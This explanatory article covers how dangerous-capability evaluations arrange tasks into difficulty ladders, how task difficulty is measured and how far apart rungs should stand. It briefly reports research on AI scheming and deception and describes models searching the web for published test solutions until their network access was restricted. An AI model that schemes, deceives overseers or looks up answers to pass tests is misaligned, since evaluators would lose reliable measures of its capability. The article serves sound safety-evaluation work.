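# Difficulty ladders in dangerous-capability testing, and what happens when AI models reach the top

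## What a difficulty ladder is and what it is meant to show

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and public institutes that examine them, test each new model for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human guidance. Evaluators can't stage the harm itself, for legal and safety reasons, so they give the model safer tasks that draw on the same skills. They often arrange these tasks in a difficulty ladder, a series of levels, or rungs, that rise from easy to hard towards a level of ability the developer has declared dangerous in advance. Success on the low rungs should give warning well before the model becomes dangerous, and failure on the high rungs should show that it has not yet reached the dangerous level.

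### Thresholds, precursors and baselines

The declared level is a capability threshold, and the developer says it will require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company safety policies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had set one of its thresholds at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), each threshold is the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. It matters that the set is minimal because testers can clear a model only by showing that it lacks something the harm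 requires.

A precursor task is easier than the dangerous activity, and evaluators choose it because a model should succeed at it first. In autonomous replication, for example, a model would copy itself and keep going without human help. Anthropic's early precursors for this included navigating computer systems, accumulating resources, exploiting security holes and deceiving people, according to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). A suite is a set of tasks that evaluators use together to test one kind of capability. To interpret a model's score on a suite, they need an expert baseline, which is how well skilled people did on the same tasks when tested. They also need good elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that bring out a model's best performance.

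### The rule-out argument

While models are weak, a developer can use a test suite to rule out a danger by showing that a model is below the threshold. Researchers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, call this an inability argument. Google DeepMind, for example, argues that a model below every level in its framework poses an acceptable risk "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to add much to a severe harm.

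For a dangerous activity D and a test task X, the reasoning runs like this:

1. D requires at least the ability that X requires. (Call this the necessity premise.)
2. The testers got as much out of the model as the people they worry about could get out of it. (The elicitation premise.)
3. With that effort behind it, the model fails X. (The test result.)
4. So the model can't do X, therefore it can't do D, and it is below the threshold.

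Write *a* for the model's ability, *x* for the ability that X demands and *d* for the ability that D demands. Line 1 gives *x* ≤ *d*. Lines 2 and 3 together give *a* < *x*, and so *a* < *d*. If the model passes X, the testers learn that *a* ≥ *x* instead, and since *x* may lie well below *d*, they can't tell on which side of *d* the model stands. (Treating ability as a single number is a simplification. A model could be good at writing attacks and hopeless at planning them.)

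*Safety Cases* (2024) states the argument in six premises, two of which are missing from this sketch. One is that the testers are about as good as users, and as the AI systems themselves, at thinking up routes to harm. The other is that the model stays incapable throughout its deployment, even as it learns or people modify it. Either premise can be false even if every line above holds for the tasks the testers chose, at the time of testing.

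The necessity premise takes work to support. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example for cyberattacks. One of its thresholds is the point at which a model lifts a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, for attacks on critical national infrastructure. The test is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target system. The paper calls for expert judgement or experiments to show that a model that fails the challenges would also fail in real attacks, and it would set the scoring bars by measuring how unaided people at each skill level perform. It also points out that evaluators under commercial pressure have a reason to pick tasks the model is bad at. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, adds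 that experts can identify the wrong bottleneck. A model that fails at devising new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of developers or users), has some direct evidence on this premise. It built precursor tests in May 2024 and direct tests of scheming in December 2024, each in easy, medium and hard versions, and later ran 22 models through both, 100 times per test. If the precursors come first, models should score higher on them than on the scheming tests. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports that this mostly held for the easy and medium versions but failed for the hard ones. Several hard precursor tasks required an odd insight that scheming doesn't, such as noticing that a filter was changing the model's own output,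 and even very capable models missed it and scored zero. It would have been wrong to treat those zeros as ruling out the ability to scheme. The result shouldn't carry too much weight, because Apollo presents it as a research note on a small suite, and its scheming tests partly measure a model's inclination to scheme as well as its ability.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, dispute the elicitation premise. In their best example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in one cybersecurity test. When another team gave the same model better tooling, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. They conclude that tests can establish only lower bounds on ability, never upper ones. This looks right as a claim about what tests can prove, since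 nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. But they grant that where the worry is human misuse, testers need only find what attackers could find, and line 2 requires no more than that. This isn't enough where the worry is a model acting on its own, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

### Why one task is not enough

Suppose evaluators had only one task, nearly as hard as the dangerous activity. Each time a model failed it, they could rule out the danger. But a weak model and one whose next version would pass could both score zero, so the evaluators would get their first warning only when a model passed a task just below the danger threshold.

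A single easy task has the opposite problem. Some model passes it early, while the developer still has plenty of time, and after that the task can't show an upper limit on a model's capabilities.

Besides giving early notice, easy tasks make the necessity premise safer. Few people would dispute that a network intruder must be able to recognise a security hole, but it is debatable whether an intruder must also be able to solve a particular very hard puzzle, as Apollo's hard tasks illustrate. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for developers well behind the leading ones, uses this reasoning. A developer treats its models as safe with respect to catastrophic risk, and leaves more thorough tests for later, as long as the models score substantially below human experts and earlier leading models on tests that take little effort to run, and their general capability also lags.

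A ladder lets evaluators use both kinds of task. The highest rung a model passes sets a lower bound on its ability, and the lowest rung it fails sets an upper bound. Evaluators can then watch these bounds rise from one release to the next. Google DeepMind (2024) said that under its first framework it would develop suites of "early warning evaluations" and run them often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold.

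A ladder's advance warning depends on models passing the tasks roughly in order of difficulty. Apollo's precursor tasks fit this pattern fairly well at the lower end. Models scored lower on the medium version than on the easy one in 75.9% of cases, higher in 8.3%, and the same in the rest. Ties were much more common between the medium and hard versions because many models scored zero on both. Barnett and Thiergart describe a worse possibility, in which a single advance produces the precursor ability and the dangerous one together. The ladder would then give no warning, although thorough testing could still catch the model before release.

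### An invented ladder and three models

Suppose a developer's threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended company network and take control of it with no human help. Its evaluators build four rungs of twenty tasks each and record how well professional security testers do on all eighty. They decide beforehand that a model passes a rung if it does at least as well as the professionals. Three models then come out, one after another.

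| Rung | Tasks | Professionals | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Spot a flaw in a short program | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Write a working attack on a known flaw | 90% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | Take over one realistic server in several steps | 85% | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| 4 | Cross a small, lightly defended network to a set target | 75% | 0% | 20% | 95% |
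| | Tasks failed, out of 80 | 11 | 55 | 20 | 1 |

Model A passes the first rung, which gives the earliest warning, and fails the other three. The developer can base the rule-out argument on the failure at any one of rungs 2, 3 or 4. If someone shows that the tasks on rung 3 are badly designed, the failures on the other two still support the conclusion.

Most of that security is gone for Model B. Rungs 1 to 3 can no longer serve as X because B passes them, so the case depends entirely on the fourth, where B scores 20% and the professionals score 75%. The argument still holds, but it is much more sensitive to elicitation. A sceptic could fairly ask whether better tools would raise B's 20% the way they raised GPT-4 Turbo's 5%.

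The argument fails for Model C because line 3 is now false for every rung on the ladder. Line 1 is still true, since crossing a well-defended network requires the ability to cross a lightly defended one. Line 2 also holds, because the testers can't have gotten too little out of a model that solved 79 of 80 tasks. The developer knows that C is at least as able as rung 4 demands, but has no upper bound on its ability. C might fail against the first competent defender it meets, or it might win every time. How far the pass should raise anyone's estimate of the danger is a separate question, which the rule-out argument doesn't address.

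The bottom row of the table shows headroom, the tasks in a suite that the best current model still fails. It shrinks from 55 tasks to 20 and then to one. Of Model B's 20 failures, 16 are on rung 4, the top rung. Model C has saturated the suite, which means that models now pass so many tasks that the score no longer distinguishes between them or sets an upper limit on their ability. A fourth model with twice C's skill could beat C by at most one task.

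Research on ordinary AI benchmarks, the public tests that developers use to compare models, defines saturation more formally. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated if the top five models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. By this measure, nearly half of 60 widely used language benchmarks were saturated. If the scores are that close together but not near the maximum, the paper calls it stagnation. In danger testing, being near the maximum matters much more than being close together. If five models all fail rung 4 by the same margin, the ladder can't rank them, but it still rules out the danger for all five. Once a model reaches the top, the ladder can no longer rule out the danger for that model, even if every competitor is far behind.

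### A saturated rung and a saturated ladder

Model B and Model C both produce some near-perfect scores, but the two cases are different. B scored 95% or more on rungs 1 and 2, which means those rungs had saturated. Nothing had gone wrong, because the evaluators built those rungs to give this warning. For this situation, Google DeepMind's framework defines alert thresholds, which should flag that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model is still far from that level, the response may include updating the alert threshold to keep what the framework calls a safety buffer.

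All of that depends on having a way to measure the remaining distance. Rung 4 provides one for Model B, but the ladder provides none for Model C. In early 2025, Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* pointed out that a model that saturates the benchmarks isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developer needs a different way to prove that it isn't. Some developers in that position have applied the stronger safeguards because they could not rule out the danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that inability arguments would not remain the main support of safety cases in the long run.

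The same gap can cause problems for regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer of Model C could still define such a tier, but its suite would have no task left that could show C was below it.

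## How the difficulty of a task is measured

Common sense was enough to order the rungs of the invented ladder, since crossing a network is plainly harder than spotting a flaw in a short program. It doesn't help much with a suite of two hundred tasks from different fields, where evaluators have to decide whether repairing a physics simulation is harder than breaking a cipher. They need a number or label that applies to both. Most of their measures describe how hard a task is for people, but one, item response theory, estimates difficulty from the models' own results.

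### Human working time

METR rates a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take many hours. METR contracts professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. These professionals get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, which are models equipped with software for running commands. On the longer tasks, the professionals earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times.

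The rating is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth gives up, the rating is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be 70 minutes. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because it predicts models' success better.

Some tasks have no successful attempts whose times can be averaged. For 21 of the original tasks, researchers estimated the time from their own quality checks and from similar tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses some of METR's tasks, describes the time for such tasks as a forecast by the task's creator. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 29% of which lack a valid measured time, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

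To get from these ratings to a model's ability, METR runs each agent several times on every task and fits a curve to the passes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *t* is the task's rating in human time. For each agent, the fitting procedure adjusts *h* and β until the curve matches the results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Agents tend to pass or fail related tasks together, such as crosswords of different sizes, so METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*.

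OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. Suppose its β was 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. That value is an illustration, but it puts the length of task that o1 completes 80% of the time at about a fifth of 39 minutes, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found across models. For an 8-minute task, log₂(39/8) is about 2.29. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.37, and σ(1.37) is 0.80. Other lengths work the same way:

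| Human time for the task | Predicted success for o1 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 8 minutes | 80% |
| 39 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 17% |

The 39 minutes measure the difficulty of the task, not how long o1 works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The ratings have two known biases, which pull in opposite directions. One comes from context, meaning what a person already knows about the project. METR's contractors start with almost none. On five-to-fifteen-minute tasks, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues also gave contractors some real bugs and chores from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Models' success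 on these jobs fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers', so the longer times aren't wrong, but they need careful reading. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. If the same ratio held elsewhere, an eight-hour task would be somewhere between half an hour and an hour and a half for an insider. (It might not hold, because the experiment covered only a handful of jobs.)

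The other bias comes from discarding failed attempts. Fewer than half the contractors succeed on many of the longer tasks, and if those who succeed are also the fast ones, the rating comes out too short. Kwa and colleagues discarded the failures because their payment scheme rewarded people for guessing or for giving up early and moving on to better-paid work. They calculated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for the contractors themselves, although METR would pay for up to eight hours per task. They consider this horizon artificially low. They are also less confident in the ratings of long tasks, and METR now labels any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

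### Years of training

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its cybersecurity tasks by the expertise a person would need to do them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice has less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires ten years or more. AISI reports a success rate for each level. Models completed apprentice-level tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% by the time of the report, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks.

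These labels fit capability thresholds better than hours do, because thresholds are often defined in terms of a kind of person. For example, Goemans and colleagues worked through a cyberattack threshold at which a model raises a non-expert to apprentice level. Tests for that threshold could come from AISI's apprentice rung.

The labels are coarse, and experience is an odd measure for a model. People need years partly because they accumulate knowledge slowly, whereas models acquire much of that knowledge in training. In the repository experiment by Kwa and colleagues, contractors got stuck on questions such as what a particular tool was for, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a working codebase. A task could therefore be labelled expert-level because it needs obscure knowledge, and a model with few of an expert's other abilities might still pass it.

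### First-solve time in hacking competitions

Organisers of capture-the-flag competitions log when the first team solves each challenge. Cybench, a benchmark of 40 challenges from four such competitions, uses this first-solve time to measure difficulty. The times range from two minutes to about 25 hours.

A first-solve time is the fastest result in a large field, while METR's rating is a typical result among a few successful professionals, so the same number of minutes means different things on the two scales. Peters, a software engineer who applied METR's method to hacking tasks in 2025, found that the best models had a horizon of about six minutes, roughly a tenth of what METR had found for software. He suspects much of the gap arose because he anchored his times to elite teams. Models may also be worse at hacking, where one wrong step can make an attack fail with no explanation. His study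 can't separate these explanations because he had competition timings for only one of his five sets of tasks and estimated most of the rest with AI help. He also ran each model only once per task.

The time a team takes to solve a competition challenge also depends on more than the challenge's difficulty. *Introducing SOLVE*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, points out that teams choose which challenges to attempt first, partly by how many points they carry. Teams also work at different hours in different time zones, and may spend some of their time waiting for a long computation to finish. Competitions attract teams of different strength, so an hour in one isn't equivalent to an hour in another. Evaluators who write a new task would have to hold a new competition to get a time for it, and the solution may then spread. Peters several times caught models searching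 the web for published solutions, until he restricted their network access.

### Scoring rubrics

Irregular developed SOLVE to rate a challenge without asking anyone to attempt it. A judge who knows the intended solution answers questions under four headings:

- how hard the code is to read and analyse
- how hard the security flaw is to find
- how hard it is to write a working attack
- how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires

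Each heading gets a score from 0 to 10. The combined score stays close to the highest of the four, so a challenge that is very hard in one respect counts as very hard overall. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve challenges that score below 4. Those from 4 to 6.9 require an experienced researcher, those from 7 to 8.9 an expert, and those from 9 up one of the best in the field.

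Irregular checked the scores against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. On logarithmic scales, SOLVE scores accounted for 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in first-solve time. The two competition statistics accounted for 88% of each other's variation, so no rubric could have done much better. This is good evidence that a judge's scores can approximate the difficulty measured in a competition, though 16 challenges is a small sample and a few were clear outliers.

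SOLVE covers the discovery and exploitation of flaws, but an attacker also has to scout the target, stay hidden, sometimes deceive people, and hold a long plan together. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* adds these four capabilities. Evaluators divide an operation into steps and score every step on each capability except planning, which gets a single score for the whole operation. If *c*₁ to *c*₅ are the five scores for a step, then

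step score = ln(e^*c*₁ + … + e^*c*₅ − 4)

The 4 removes the contribution of unused capabilities, each of which adds e⁰, or 1. A step that scores 3.0 for writing the attack and 1.9 for staying hidden gets 3.2 overall, and a step with two scores of 3.0 gets 3.7. The hardest capability mostly determines a step's score because Irregular treats each point on the scale as a roughly exponential increase in difficulty. Irregular combines the steps into a total with a formula of the same form, then adds a fifth of the planning score.

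In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step operation modelled on a hacking group with reported links to Russian intelligence, the hardest step scores 3.4, low enough that a newcomer could in principle manage every step. The whole operation scores 5.4, well inside the band for experienced researchers. Planning accounts for about 0.8 of the two-point difference, and combining the ten steps for the other 1.2. It seems right that a long operation is harder than its hardest step, but the size of the increase depends on how the evaluators divide the operation. Two steps at 3.0 together score about 0.7 more than one, so dividing an operation more finely can raise its total unless the smaller steps also get lower scores.

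Another problem with rubrics at the top of a ladder is that the judge must know the answer. Irregular says a judge can't score a challenge that requires finding a flaw unless the judge has been told what the flaw is. So if a capability threshold concerns the discovery of new flaws in real software, SOLVE can rate only the practice tasks leading up to that activity, not the activity itself.

### Item response theory

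Exam designers needed a way to compare students who had answered different questions. Item response theory (IRT) does this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who passed what. Its two-parameter version is

P(success) = σ(α × (θ − *b*))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task on the same scale, and α is the task's discrimination, or how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. Take a task with a difficulty of 2 and two models with abilities of 1 and 3. If α is 1, the models pass 27% and 73% of the time. If α is 3, they pass 5% and 95% of the time, and the task separates them much better.

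A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations from the results alone, by searching for the values that best reproduce them. A task is therefore rated as hard if only models that do well on other tasks can pass it. METR's formula is a modified form of this one, with the logarithm of human time in place of *b* and one slope per agent instead of one per task. Using human time gives METR a result in minutes. Pure IRT has no natural unit, and adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all its predictions the same.

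Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks. They work at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and at Google DeepMind. In their version, a model's percentage score replaces the probability of success:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α now reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible pairings, but models that took several benchmarks allow the rest to be compared. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder, and the fit can then compare models that took only one of the two.

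Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its α to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. Using average scores lets them include benchmarks without published results for individual questions, but it also means that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the questions were the same.

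IRT is least reliable when nearly every model fails. Suppose the best model has an ability of 3 and a task has an α of 2. If the task's difficulty is 5, the model passes 1.8% of the time, and if it is 7, the model passes 0.03% of the time. Ten runs will probably produce ten failures either way, so the results can't show which difficulty is right. Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. On a difficulty ladder, this error is unsafe because it makes the top rung look harder to reach than it is.

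### Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

Human completion times, training levels, first-solve times and rubrics all rank tasks by how hard they are for people. Evaluators use that ranking to interpret models' results, which makes sense only if tasks that are harder for people are generally harder for models too. Irregular, whose scores refer to human difficulty, says it is unclear even in theory whether this is true.

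Across a whole suite, ranking tasks by human time gives mostly the same order as ranking them by how often models succeed. In the original METR data, human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in models' average success. Ho and colleagues' capability scores, which use no human timings, also correlate closely with METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85).

The time a task takes people is a much weaker guide to a model's success among tasks of similar length. In METR's tests, which now run each task six times, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, where the formula predicts success about half the time, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were an independent coin toss, only about one task in 32 would give six identical results, but about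 two in three did.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. A version of METR's formula predicted that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. So the 50% success rate at a model's horizon comes mostly from averaging over tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and less from luck on individual runs.

They also used IRT to estimate each task's difficulty for models and plotted it against the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

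Different models tend to have difficulty with the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they completed. So there seems to be an order of difficulty for models, and human time captures only part of it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples of tasks that are quick for people but hard for AI systems. In METR's repository experiment, the easiest job for the maintainers was writing simple comments in ten files, which took them under five minutes. The models failed at it in all of about 30 runs.

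The match also varies with the subject and the developer. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work, some of it by METR, in which human time predicted success poorly for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images.

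Failing one task therefore doesn't show that a model would fail another that takes people longer, unless the longer task includes the skill the model lacks. For example, o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, completed several tasks that take people more than four hours, while failing many shorter ones. This weakens one way of supporting the necessity premise in the rule-out argument, which is to argue that a model that fails a two-hour test must be incapable of a dangerous activity that takes experts a week. Human time is more useful for a rung with many tasks than for a single task, because the tasks that are unusually easy or hard for models partly cancel out.

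Nguyen and Fithian use both kinds of evidence. They estimate difficulty from the models' results, then work out how that difficulty relates to human time, so the result is still in minutes and hours. For a task that every model fails, however, the estimate depends heavily on the relationship found among other tasks. The longest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same relationship.

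## How far apart the rungs should stand

A rung can give useful warning only if it is well below the threshold, because models keep improving while the developer notices that one has passed the rung and prepares safeguards. The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty, but it lets evaluators calculate how far below the threshold a rung should be, because METR has tracked how fast models' time horizons grow.

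### The spacing condition

Suppose the time horizon doubles every *d* days. The developer assesses its models every *D* days and needs *L* days to prepare the stronger safeguards. Let *T* be the threshold and *W* the warning rung, both in hours of human work. A model passes a rung when its horizon reaches the rung's length.

In the worst case, the developer's best model falls just short of *W* on the day of an assessment. Nothing looks wrong, and the next assessment comes *D* days later. By then the horizon has grown to *W* × 2^(*D*/*d*), the model passes, and work on the safeguards begins. When they are ready, another *L* days later, the horizon is *W* × 2^((*D*+*L*)/*d*). For this to be no higher than *T*, the rung must satisfy

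*W* ≤ *T* / 2^((*D*+*L*)/*d*)

Suppose the threshold is at 40-hour tasks, and *D* and *L* are both 90 days. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, close to the seven months Kwa and colleagues found for the period from 2019, the exponent is 180/207, or 0.87. The factor is 1.8, so the warning rung can stand as high as 22 hours. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, the exponent is 2.02 and the factor is 4.1, so the rung can stand no higher than about 10 hours. These numbers are only an illustration, because developers usually define thresholds by the harm a model could contribute to, not by hours of work.

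Saving a day in testing helps as much as saving a day in preparation, because only the sum of *D* and *L* matters. A developer that builds its safeguards in advance, so that *L* is zero, could put the rung at 20 hours even with the faster doubling. METR says one of its time-horizon evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. Adding two weeks to the sum raises the factor from 4.1 to 4.5 and lowers the rung to just under 9 hours.

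A sensible spacing is to double the human time at each rung. With an 89-day doubling time, the horizon roughly doubles between quarterly assessments, so models would pass about one more rung per assessment on a ladder with rungs at 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours. Closer rungs would locate a model more exactly, but models would pass several at once, and each rung needs its own tasks and expert baseline. Doubling works less well for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in difficulty below 30 minutes, so models would probably pass rungs at 4, 8 and 16 minutes at almost the same time.

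### Which doubling time to use

METR's estimates of the doubling time differ by more than a factor of two, depending mainly on how far back the data go. The figures below come from its January 2026 update, in which the newest model was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The last two columns apply each doubling time to the 40-hour example.

| METR task suite | Models released since | Doubling time | Factor | Highest warning rung |
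| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 170 tasks | 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 21 hours |
| Original, 170 tasks | 2023 | 165 days | 2.1 | 19 hours |
| Original, 170 tasks | 2024 | 109 days | 3.1 | 13 hours |
| Enlarged, 228 tasks | 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 | 15 hours |
| Enlarged, 228 tasks | 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 10 hours |

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already mentioned a possible acceleration to a doubling every four months in 2024. For models since 2023, METR gives a 95% range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time on the enlarged task suite, which would put the warning rung between 12.5 and 18 hours. It gives no range for the 89-day figure, which rests on fewer models. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that affected its measurements, so the 89-day figure is approximate.

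Uncertainty about human working times affects METR's estimated time horizons more than their growth trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would move a 10-hour rung by an hour or so. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's harder tasks may also have gone to stronger people, a bias that remains untested. If so, the time ratings for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

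Some evidence also supports a slower rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that horizons on real research work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests and are growing more slowly. He estimates that OpenAI's models have an 80% success rate on internal tasks about 16 minutes long, a thirty-third of the length implied by extrapolating METR's data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough fit of METR's curve to those two bands puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles about every five months, which would allow a warning rung at about 18 hours.

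Naam's thirty-threefold gap is relevant to where the threshold should be, but if the gap is constant, it doesn't affect the spacing between rungs, because the formula uses only the rate of growth. His claim about growth is what matters for the spacing, and it is strongest at 80% success. For many dangerous activities, a lower success rate is more relevant, because an attacker who fails can often try again.

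More recent evidence points the other way. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

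If progress at twice the speed means half the doubling time, the warning rung has to be much lower, because halving *d* squares the factor. The factor rises from 4.1 to about 16, and the warning rung for a 40-hour threshold drops from 10 hours to 2.4. At the ends of METR's range, it would be at 6.5 hours or about 36 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in METR's January table, so on the central estimate, models had passed the right place for the warning rung before anyone had measured the acceleration.

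Developers can't be sure which of these rates will hold over the next six months. If they set a rung too low, they pay for safeguards early, but if they set it too high, they won't have safeguards in place when a model reaches the threshold. It therefore seems sensible to plan with the shortest doubling time that the evidence makes plausible. Estimating that time will get harder as horizons exceed what the tests can measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

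The rate may also differ by field. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but very different time horizons, so a developer with a biology threshold would need measurements from biology.

### Jumps between models

The formula treats progress as a smooth curve, but a developer's best model stays the same for weeks or months and then a new one replaces it. On METR's original suite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released eight weeks later, had one of 289 minutes, or 2.4 times as long. Smooth growth with an 89-day doubling time would have produced a factor of about 1.5. (The jump is poorly measured. METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which allows for no jump at all or for a tenfold one.)

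For a developer that tests every new model, the largest jump between successive models (*J*, expressed as a ratio) is a better guide to spacing the rungs than the average rate of improvement. If the current model is just short of the warning rung, the next may score about *J* times the rung's level, so the rung must be no higher than the threshold divided by *J*. If another model arrives while the developer is still preparing safeguards, the divisor becomes *J*². With a *J* of 2.4 and a threshold of 40 hours, the rung should be at about 17 hours in the first case and 7 in the second.

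The developer can partly control this by holding back the second model until the safeguards are ready, or by testing partly trained versions of a model so that no untested step is too large. Neither measure helps if the jump has already happened during a training run that nobody paused for testing. The next jump could also be larger than any so far, so a cautious developer would add a margin to *J* as well.

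### Fixed steps of training compute

The first company policies tried to control the size of the steps by scheduling tests according to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra calculation. It also called for testing every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in draft that December, set the step at a twofold increase.

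Anthropic added a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between its warning tests and the dangerous level. The reasoning is the same as for the spacing condition, with compute in place of time. A model that falls just short of the warning can grow at most fourfold in effective compute before the next test, which leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare. That margin would not have covered months of work on safeguards at the usual pace of growth, but the policy didn't rely on it, because Anthropic also committed to pausing if its safeguards were not ready. A real pause stops the horizon from growing, so *L* no longer matters.

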